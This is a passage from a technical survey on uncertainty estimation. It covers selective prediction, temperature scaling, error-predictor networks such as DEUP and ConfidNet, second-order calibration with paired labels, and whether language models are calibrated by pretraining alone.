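- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

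A gap of 0.20 can have different causes. If nothing beyond the network's confidence could help separate its right predictions from its wrong ones, its ranking error would be zero, and the gap would come from noise and the network's limits. If some other score could separate all 74 right predictions from the 26 wrong ones, the whole gap would be ranking error.

The printed formula for $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ doesn't match its description. For two classes, it averages the distance between the probability that the prediction is right and the probability that the label is class 1. If a model always predicts class 1 and the true probability of class 1 is 0.2, these two probabilities are equal and the formula gives zero. With noise of 0.2 and no ranking error, the bound would then limit the gap to 0.2, but the gap at 20% coverage is 0.8. Measuring the term as described in the list gives 0.6,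 and the bound then holds. The experiments measure the gap directly, so this error doesn't affect them.

Several of those experiments change one source of error at a time. More flexible models had smaller gaps, and noisier labels lowered accuracy at every coverage. Distribution shift widened the gap on CIFAR-10, where the area between the oracle's curve and the network's grew from 0.004 on clean photographs to 0.106 on the most heavily corrupted ones. For a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of a set of exam questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so some of the noisiest may have been hard rather than noisy.

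Another experiment tests whether better calibration closes the gap. Rabanser and Papernot compared four sources of confidence on CIFAR-100. Two were an ordinary softmax and the same softmax after temperature scaling. The third was self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain training examples as it goes, and the fourth was an ensemble of five networks. Rabanser's thesis gives the results, with the gap averaged over all levels of coverage:

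| Confidence from | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Softmax after temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

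Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's miscalibration but left its gap almost unchanged. The ensemble did much better, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to its reordering of the inputs. That is probably part of the reason, but an ensemble also changes the predictions and is usually more accurate. Only the comparison between the first two rows holds the predictions fixed.

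### When a temperature changes the order

A correction that maps each confidence to a new one without ever reversing two of them can't improve the ordering. Temperature scaling is a correction of this kind with two classes, but not with three or more, because it acts on the logits. If the top logit exceeds the others by gaps $\Delta_j$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

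Consider two inputs with three classes:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.436 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.356 |

The two inputs swap places in the confidence ranking as the temperature rises. The first has two classes with similar logits and a third far below them, while the second has one class clearly ahead. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, so the second input ranks higher. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit lies above the average of all the logits, so the first ranks higher. A model that could answer only one of the two would therefore answer the second at low temperatures and the first at very high ones.

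Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but argue that such swaps require finely tuned logits and affect a vanishingly small share of inputs. They reason that two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. But the order stays reversed once the temperature passes the crossing point. The two inputs here cross at about 1.3, well below the 2.14 fitted to the VGG19 network in the previous section. The effect on selective prediction depends on how many pairs cross between 1 and the fitted temperature, and on whether the new order is any better. The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence than this argument that the swaps matter little, because the average gap moved by no more than 0.001, however many inputs changed places.

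### The evidence on calibration and abstention

Some studies find that improving calibration makes abstention worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) tested training methods such as mixup, label smoothing and focal loss, which improve calibration by lowering confidence on every example. Correct predictions became underconfident and harder to distinguish from wrong ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's softmax gave lower risk than the popular calibration methods. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were also worse than the ordinary softmax at catching mistakes.

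However, *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that the right calibration technique can help detect errors in certain tasks. Rabanser and Papernot also cite *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers, as finding that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "calibration" refers to different methods. Mixup and focal loss change what the network learns, so they can improve or worsen how it ranks inputs by confidence. Temperature scaling doesn't change the network's weights and can reorder only some inputs, so a large improvement or decline in the ranking would be surprising. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* also reports that calibration and error detection can improve together.

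More flexible corrections are also unreliable. Rabanser's thesis lists vector scaling among the ways to improve an ordering, but Rabanser and Papernot's paper advises against it, citing evidence that it consistently lowers AUROC. The paper also warns against histogram binning, which leaves a model to choose at random among the inputs in each bin.

A network's initial confidence scores can rank its predictions very poorly. In the comparison of 523 classifiers, one vision transformer reached 99% accuracy by answering only the 47% of images on which it was most confident. Another network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, couldn't reach 99% at any coverage because even its most confident predictions included too many mistakes.

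*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) suggests that classifiers that are poor at abstaining are often easy to fix. It tested more than 20 adjustable confidence scores, all computed from the logits, on 84 ImageNet classifiers. After tuning, classifiers of similar accuracy were about equally good at abstaining, including some that had been very poor at it. The easiest to improve were underconfident. For the classifiers tested, much of the information needed to rank predictions better was already in the logits, but the usual softmax confidence captured it poorly. Rabanser and Papernot, by contrast, conclude that a better ranking needs richer information, such as a network's internal features or the votes of an ensemble.

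### What a calibrated threshold adds

If confidence is calibrated, a user can work out selective risk without labels. Among answers given at confidence $c$, a share $1-c$ are wrong, so the risk above a threshold $\tau$ is

$$R = E[1 - c \mid c \ge \tau] \le 1 - \tau$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the corrected photograph network answers the sixty photographs with confidence 0.80. The formula predicts a risk of 0.20, which is the actual risk. The original network answers the same sixty photographs, but its confidence of 0.9 implies a risk of 0.10, half the true figure. Calibration has made the predicted risk accurate without changing which photographs the network answers at this threshold.

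Calibrated confidence is most useful when the costs change. Suppose a clinic hires more doctors, and the cost of declining, $d$, falls from 0.3 to 0.1. With calibrated confidence, the clinic can raise its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. If its confidence scores only rank cases well, it has to use labelled cases to search for a new threshold.

Ranking answers by confidence is enough to discard the least confident tenth, but keeping the error rate below 5% also requires knowing how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence. In every method described here, that knowledge comes from labels, which the engineer uses either to calibrate the confidence or to set the threshold.

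## Can a network learn to predict its own errors?

Researchers can also use held-out labels to train a second network to predict how wrong the first one will be on each input. This second network can learn patterns that the first network's confidence doesn't reflect, such as a tendency to mislabel animals photographed in snow. Predicting the total error is fairly straightforward, but it is much harder to work out how much of it comes from the first network's lack of knowledge and how much from randomness in the labels.

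### Fitting a second network to the losses

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, describe a general method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. With a fixed training set it has four steps:

1. Train the main network as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run labelled held-out examples through it and record its loss on each one.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor $e$, to predict the recorded loss from the input, by minimising the squared difference between the two.
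4. Subtract an estimate $a$ of aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$, estimates the main network's epistemic uncertainty on input $x$.

The loss on an input can vary because different annotators may label it differently. Squared error is the right choice in step 3 because, as with the Brier score, the average outcome minimizes it, and here that average is the expected loss on the input. Suppose 60% of annotators would label a photograph "cat" and 40% "dog", and the network gives cat a probability of 0.9. Its log loss is 0.105 if the label is cat and 2.303 if it is dog, so the expected loss is 0.984. Minimizing absolute error instead would lead to a prediction of the median loss, 0.105, which does not reflect the much larger loss when the label is dog.

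Because annotators disagree, even the best possible forecaster, which would give cat a probability of 0.6, would have an expected loss of 0.673. This is the aleatoric part of the model's expected loss. The remaining 0.311 is the excess risk, which better training could remove. Lahlou and colleagues use this excess risk as their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Step 4 uses 0.673 for $a$, a value that has to be known or estimated. If the outcomes have no randomness, $a$ is zero. If someone can collect several outcomes for the same input, as biologists do when they repeat an experiment, $a$ can be estimated from the variation among them. For numerical predictions with squared loss, two outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ are enough to give an unbiased estimate, $(y_1 - y_2)^2/2$. When neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues set $a$ to zero and treat the predicted loss as a cautious estimate of epistemic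 uncertainty.

The error predictor must be trained on losses from examples the main network did not train on. A network that has memorised its training set makes almost no mistakes there, so the error predictor would learn to predict small errors everywhere. The same problem arises with Joy and colleagues' temperature for each input. When data arrive gradually, DEUP avoids setting examples aside by recording the loss on each new example just before the main network trains on it.

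An error predictor can learn about mistakes that all the networks in an ensemble share, if those mistakes occur in its data. Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal them. Lahlou and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and then shown house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for their error predictor, DEUP, and 0.381 for an ensemble. Both had an AUROC of 0.933 for telling house numbers apart from CIFAR-10 photographs.

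That is a modest gain, and the comparison favours DEUP because its error predictor was trained on errors from unfamiliar classes. To produce those errors, Lahlou and colleagues held out some of the ten classes, trained on the others and recorded the losses on the held-out classes. They also set aleatoric uncertainty to zero, so the test shows that DEUP can predict errors but not that it can separate their causes.

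### ConfidNet, SLURP and AlphaFold

Other error predictors differ mainly in what they learn to predict. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019 for classifiers, learns to predict the probability that the main network gave to the correct class. If the network gives cat 0.67, dog 0.24 and horse 0.09, and the label is dog, the target is 0.24. This is more informative than a target of right or wrong. With $K$ classes, the main network's prediction must be right if the target is above one half and wrong if it is below $1/K$. *SLURP* (Yu, Franchi and Aldea, 2021) reports that ConfidNet performs well in classification but has to retune part of the main network.

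SLURP leaves the main network untouched and predicts an error for every pixel, for example in a map of distances estimated from a photograph. A side network receives the photograph and the finished map, because some errors follow edges in the map while others involve small or distant objects that the map omits. Its target is

$$\tanh\bigl(\lambda\,|f(x) - y|\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted distance, $y$ the true one and $\lambda$ a scaling constant. The tanh function squeezes every error into the range from 0 to 1, so that a few huge errors don't dominate training. The price is that the output is no longer an average error. With $\lambda = 1$, a pixel that is equally likely to be off by 0 or by 3 metres has an average target of 0.50, which corresponds to a steady error of 0.55 metres, although the average error is 1.5. In an experiment with a one-dimensional curve, Yu and colleagues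 found that SLURP's uncertainty bands fitted the curve closely, while an ensemble showed little uncertainty in the region that the training data covered.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure network, gives a confidence from 0 to 100 for each residue (one amino acid in the protein's chain). During training, each residue gets a score based on how many of its predicted distances to nearby atoms match the experimental structure within set tolerances. A small additional output learns to predict this score. Jumper and colleagues (2021) compared predicted and actual scores for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76, so the predictions ranked the chains fairly well. The fitted line had a slope of almost exactly one, so the predicted scores were also close to the actual ones on average.

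AlphaFold learns to estimate its confidence on the same structures it trains on, which seems to conflict with the warning about training errors. This probably works because AlphaFold still makes errors of many sizes on those structures, whereas a classifier that has memorised its training labels makes hardly any errors on them.

### Two coins and one toss

All these methods estimate total error. Some networks are designed to report epistemic uncertainty separately by outputting a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order prediction. For example, suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The right probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. A second-order prediction can distinguish them by putting all its weight on 0.5 for the fair coin, and half its weight on 0 and half on 1 for the trick coin.

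To train such a network in the ordinary way, one needs a loss $L(R, y)$ that compares the reported distribution $R$ with a single outcome $y$. Suppose that $Q$ is the distribution an honest report would give, and $\bar p$ is the average probability of heads under $Q$. The expected loss from reporting $R$ is

$$E_{p \sim Q}\bigl[p\,L(R, \text{heads}) + (1-p)\,L(R, \text{tails})\bigr] = \bar p\,L(R, \text{heads}) + (1-\bar p)\,L(R, \text{tails})$$

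The expected loss does not depend on the spread of $Q$. Both coins have an average of 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Under any loss on single labels, the best report for the fair coin is therefore also the best for the trick coin. This means no such loss can be strictly proper for second-order predictions, as log loss is for ordinary ones.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed how this problem affects losses that researchers actually use. A common approach draws a probability from the reported distribution, scores it with an ordinary loss and averages over the draws. With squared error, the result is

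$$(y - \bar r)^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the reported distribution. Any spread in the report adds to the loss, so the best report puts all its weight on one value. After a single toss, a network trained this way would already report complete certainty about the coin.

The usual remedy adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with coin tosses. They measured the spread of the best report by its entropy, which was 0 for complete certainty and 9.97 for a uniform distribution. The uncertainty depended largely on the choice of $\lambda$. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 with a $\lambda$ of 0.00001, 7.4 with 0.1 and 9.6 with 1.

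For large $N$, their figures closely match a report with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda/(2N)}$ after $N$ tosses. The usual standard error for the share of heads is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The two agree only if $\lambda = 2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.095 for the biased one, so choosing the right penalty requires already knowing $p$. The simulation was also more favorable than the loss in the theory. Its uncertainty shrinks as tosses accumulate, which implies a single penalty for the whole series. With a penalty on each toss, the spread would settle at a fixed width regardless of the number of tosses.

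Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then studied losses in general and proved that no proper second-order loss exists under certain conditions, which they acknowledge don't cover every case. One theorem is too broad as printed, though the main conclusion still holds. With two classes, squared error applied to the average $\bar r$ meets the theorem's conditions and is proper, because reporting the true average is always optimal. But this loss ignores the spread of the reported distribution, so it doesn't reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty.

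### Two tosses

The coins become distinguishable when each one is tossed twice:

| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

With pairs of tosses, an ordinary proper loss now favours the right answer for each coin. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method by collecting two independent labels for each input and training a network to predict the pair. The title refers to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Seeing the first label helps the network predict the second only if there was something it did not know. Seeing the first toss of a fair coin therefore doesn't help, but with the trick coin it reveals what the second toss will be.

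The amount of help measures epistemic uncertainty. Take a group of inputs that the network can't tell apart, and let $p$ be the true probability of a label, which may vary within the group. The chance that both labels match it is the average of $p^2$, so

$$\text{Var}(p) = P(\text{both heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2$$

This gives $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ for the fair coin and $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ for the trick coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs if and only if it gets this variance right for each group. They call this property second-order calibration. It also provides error bars. If the network predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.0005, then the true probability lies within 0.1 of 0.5 for at least 95% of such inputs.

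Once trained, the network needs no second label. It computes the probability of an answer, then recomputes that probability as if someone else had just given the same answer.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, using the annotators' vote shares as the true probabilities. They also tested it on a harder version with more classes and the middle of each picture scrambled. The table compares the variance each method predicted with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over classes. They trained the other methods on the same labels, but as separate examples instead of pairs.

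| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted (harder) | Actual (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network (second-order loss) | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

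The ensemble's predicted variance didn't change on the harder version, although its actual error nearly tripled. The networks trained on pairs predicted their own error much more closely, and their accuracy was similar to the ensemble's.

The same idea works when the answer is a sentence. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". A statement can have a low probability because the model is uncertain about the digit or because there are many ways to phrase the answer. To separate these two causes, they divide the probability of a statement by its probability after the model has been given the same statement once. If the model is certain of the digit but gives ten phrasings equal probability, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1. If there is only one phrasing but the model gives ten digits equal probability, the ratio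 is 0.1/1, or 0.1.

For a calibrated model, the chance that a statement is false is at most one minus this ratio. This is because the ratio equals $E[p]^2/E[p^2]$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is never more than the chance that $p$ is above zero. In the experiment, the share of false statements mostly stayed within this limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for some malformed statements it reached 10,000 or more.

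### More than two labels

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, require the whole predicted distribution to be right, not just its variance. Among all inputs that receive the same second-order prediction, the true probabilities must be spread exactly as predicted. Their example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half one that clearly doesn't. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but if two doctors label each scan, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

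If a model has this property, called higher-order calibration, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over the group, whatever the data look like. This guarantee doesn't apply to individual scans, since the model doesn't distinguish between scans in the group.

One way to achieve it, similar to histogram binning, is to group held-out inputs by the model's prediction, collect $k$ labels for each input, and use the resulting collection of vote shares as the prediction for the group. With $K$ classes, the remaining error from having only $k$ labels is at most $K/(2\sqrt{k})$, which falls slowly as $k$ grows. Some quantities need few labels, though. If aleatoric uncertainty is measured by $4p(1-p)$, two labels per input are enough, because they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ and doubling the disagreement rate gives the uncertainty.

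The number of inputs can be a bigger obstacle. To keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability, the bound that Ahdritz and colleagues prove requires about 1,000 inputs in each group with two classes and two labels per input, and almost 13 million with ten classes and ten labels. Fewer inputs can be enough on real data. On CIFAR-10H, with 5,000 photographs used to fit the predictions, their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as they used more than two labels per photograph. Photographs with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people still recognised easily.

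Each kind of estimate therefore needs different data, if one is not willing to make assumptions about how the labels arise:

| What the model estimates | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Expected total error | One for each held-out input |
| Average disagreement between labels, and the variance of the true probabilities | Two independent labels for each input |
| The full distribution of the true probabilities | Many for each input, and exact only in the limit |

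All of these are labels, but only some of the information in them is about the model's mistakes. The rate at which two annotators disagree doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so it helps explain the model's errors only when combined with a signal of whether the model was correct.

Repeated labels also have limits. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, a patient's outcome happens only once, so it provides only one label. A second doctor can give another opinion, but comparing the opinions measures how much doctors vary. If all doctors misread a certain kind of scan in the same way, their opinions will agree and the mistake will go unnoticed.

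### Uncertainty from assumptions

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before seeing the data. Bayesian methods start from a prior and update it with the data. Suppose that half the coins in a box are fair, a quarter have two heads and a quarter have two tails. If a coin drawn at random lands heads, the chance that it is fair is still one half. After a second head, the chance drops to one third. This calculation uses no second-order loss, and the uncertainty is correct if the assumption about the box is correct.

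Most photographs in a training set have only one label, which can't show how much repeated labels would vary. A Bayesian neural network estimates this variation from the labels of similar photographs, and the prior and the network's design determine which photographs count as similar.

Epinets approximate this with little extra compute. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) adds a small network, the epinet, to an existing one. The epinet takes the main network's features and a random input $z$, and its output is added to the logits. This output has a trainable part and a fixed part with random weights. Training uses single labels and ordinary log loss. Where there are data, the trainable part learns to offset the variation that $z$ causes in the fixed part. Elsewhere the variation remains and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For the trick coin, a positive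 $z$ might give heads and a negative $z$ tails. Averaging over $z$ then gives the correct probabilities, 0.5 for one head and 0.5 for two heads in a row.

On ImageNet, a network with an epinet predicted several labels jointly much better than an ensemble of 100 networks did, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for single images were about as good as before. Osband and colleagues prove that a simple linear epinet approaches the exact Bayesian answer as $z$ gains dimensions, provided that the data follow the assumed linear model. The amount of uncertainty depends on the size and design of the fixed random part, and single labels can't be used to check whether these are right. In the tests by Johnson and colleagues, the squared error that the epinet predicted was about a fifth of its actual squared error on ordinary photographs and about half on the harder ones.

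In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) object to using probabilities to represent ignorance. Probabilities must sum to one, so even someone who knows nothing about a coin has to divide the total among the options. Possibility theory requires only that the most plausible option score 1, so someone who knows nothing can give every option a 1. Evidence then lowers the score of any option that fits it less well than the best one does. After two heads, a two-headed coin scores 1, a fair coin 0.25 and a two-tailed coin 0.

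Ni and colleagues apply this to a network's weights. Weight settings that fit the training data better are more possible, and a prediction is as possible as the best-fitting setting that produces it. Finding that setting for every prediction would be impractical, so they derive a simple formula by assuming that the network is flexible enough. They then train a second-order network to approximate the result, and report that their method matches or beats other second-order methods on a range of benchmarks.

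The loss now follows from stated assumptions, which answers the complaint that second-order losses have no justification. The two-coin argument still applies, because this method also trains on single labels. The published training code also adds a penalty with an adjustable weight, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on how that weight is set.

Ahdritz and colleagues raise a related objection to Bayesian methods. The guarantees of these methods typically assume that some setting of the model matches the true probabilities, which is hard to check. Johnson and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, uncertainty estimates can be too low even with plenty of data. In their example, an ensemble and a standard Bayesian method both gave low uncertainty estimates for part of a curve that they had fitted badly. Testing on inputs with two labels each would expose such a failure, even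 if the model had trained on only one label per input.

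## Are language models calibrated by pretraining alone?

A language model first trains on ordinary text, without anyone marking its answers right or wrong. Several studies have found that the resulting base models are nonetheless well calibrated on many kinds of question, and that the later training that turns them into assistants usually makes their calibration worse. Whether base models are calibrated without a signal of correctness depends on what they learn from the text.

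### Predicting the next token

A base model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and lowers the log loss. For a question $x$ whose answer in the text has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term in the loss is a classification problem, with the vocabulary as the classes and the actual next token as the label. If 80% of the passages containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney", the loss is lowest when the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

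Image classifiers are trained with the same loss as language models but often end up overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to when training stops. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas classifier developers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, as happened with Guo and colleagues' ResNet.

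### Multiple-choice letters

On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the answer is a single token, so the model's probability for "B" is its confidence in answer B. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on such questions. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

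The model had to see the answer options, because without them it divides its probability among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and no single phrase's probability shows how likely it is to name the right man. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, had encountered this problem when they scored the full text of each candidate answer with three earlier models, T5, BART and GPT-2. Calibration was poor, and many confidences were close to 0 or 1. In one example, the correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, which rose to 0.94 when they reworded it as "dedicated". The models they criticised most included UnifiedQA, which had further training on question answering, so the results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

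Lettered options also make the task easier, because the model only has to compare them with one another. When *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* replaced the last option with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and accuracy and calibration fell.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse. Yet the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell what had damaged its calibration.

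Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open-weight models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU after pretraining alone, but that its post-trained versions are overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) shows the same overconfidence in other post-trained Llama models. Both papers use the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence.

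Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried to separate two possible causes, the extra training and the chat format that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. They tested six models on MMLU, and found these ECEs:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
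| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training added 0.13 to the ECE and the chat format another 0.03, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points in total. So the extra training did most of the damage. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but the figures fit the top answer alone. The smaller Gemma's 0.42 is almost exactly its error rate, which is the ECE of a model that is certain every time.)

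### Confidence in a meaning

Most questions aren't multiple choice, and their answers can be phrased in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by sampling. They ask a model the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1, group the responses by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's semantic confidence. If 35 responses to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the confidence is 0.70. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer. It is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that among all questions with a confidence of 0.70, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

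Pretraining doesn't obviously lead to this. The loss compares tokens, and "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation in three steps:

1. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its log loss. They prove this.
2. Pretraining has already made any such adjustment that the model could easily learn. This is a conjecture.
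3. The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers. They prove part of this and conjecture the rest.

### Miscalibration as a missed gain

The equivalence in the proof extends the idea of local loss optimality, which Błasiok and colleagues developed for yes-or-no predictions. Let $S$ be the set of all strings with the model's most common meaning, and let $c$ be their total probability. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in $S$ by $e^{\tau}$, then rescales so that everything sums to one. It can use a different $\tau$ for each level of confidence. On a question with the reference answer $y$, the loss changes by

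$$\log\bigl(1 + c\,(e^{\tau} - 1)\bigr) - \tau\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the reference answer has the most common meaning and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - \mathbf{1}[y \in S]$. Averaged over all questions with confidence $c$, that is confidence minus accuracy. If the two are equal at every level, the slopes are all zero, and because the loss is convex in $\tau$, no adjustment can lower it. If they differ at some level, a small adjustment there will help.

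Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions on which its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of its most probable meaning by 0.643 and renormalising lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the log loss by 0.023 per question. For log loss, an approximate version of the theorem implies that the squared calibration error is at most half the largest reduction in loss that an adjustment could bring. Guaranteeing an error below 0.03 therefore requires ruling out any reduction above about 0.002 per question.

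The second step depends on whether pretraining achieves gains this small. Nakkiran and colleagues argue, as Błasiok and colleagues did for deep networks in general, that training should make every easy improvement. The theorem they cite in support again covers an idealised procedure, not actual pretraining. The argument also needs the model to have nothing to gain on each kind of question separately, and trivia questions are a tiny part of the training text. The model can be calibrated on both trivia and arithmetic only if it can tell them apart, which is easy for the datasets in the experiments.

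Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a cruder kind of miscalibration is also small after pretraining. They take all the strings whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, and compare the total probability of those strings under the model with their total under the training distribution. A model that gives every string the same probability passes this test perfectly, so passing it requires no knowledge of the language.

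### Why the model must foresee its own answers

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so it can't directly adjust the probability of the whole answer. It would have to start raising or lowering the probability of answers like "Paris" with its first word.

Suppose it begins its answer with "Paris" 30% of the time, "The" 60% of the time and "Rome" 10% of the time. Two thirds of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Paris, so its total confidence in Paris is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. To lower this to 0.6, it has to multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.643, leave "Rome" alone, and multiply "The" by 0.762, before rescaling. That last number depends on the two thirds. In general, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the multiplier for a token is

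$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up with the favourite meaning if the model picks that token. A small circuit can make the whole adjustment if something else supplies the values of $g$.

The model only has to be able to predict its own answer, not the correct one. This seems easy for "What is the capital of France?", but for a long calculation the model may have no way to predict its answer before working through the steps.

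The theorem is about what a circuit could compute, and doesn't prove that training would find the circuit. The argument also covers only the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect a model's full list of probabilities to be calibrated, because there would be too many adjustments to learn.

From this, they predict that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. They also predict that training with a loss other than log loss can break this calibration, as can chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before answering.

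### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: GSM8K (primary-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to give a short answer, a full sentence or, on the mathematics datasets, written-out reasoning. They ran more than 650 evaluations, each on up to 10,000 questions with 50 responses per question. Another language model extracted or grouped the answers when they were in sentences or the questions were non-mathematical. They measured calibration with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05.

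Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, which supports the idea that calibration here depends on meaning rather than phrasing. Size also made little difference, unlike in the multiple-choice results, where larger base models were better calibrated. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and accuracy was not correlated with calibration error. A small model can answer few questions correctly and still be calibrated if its answers to the rest are scattered.

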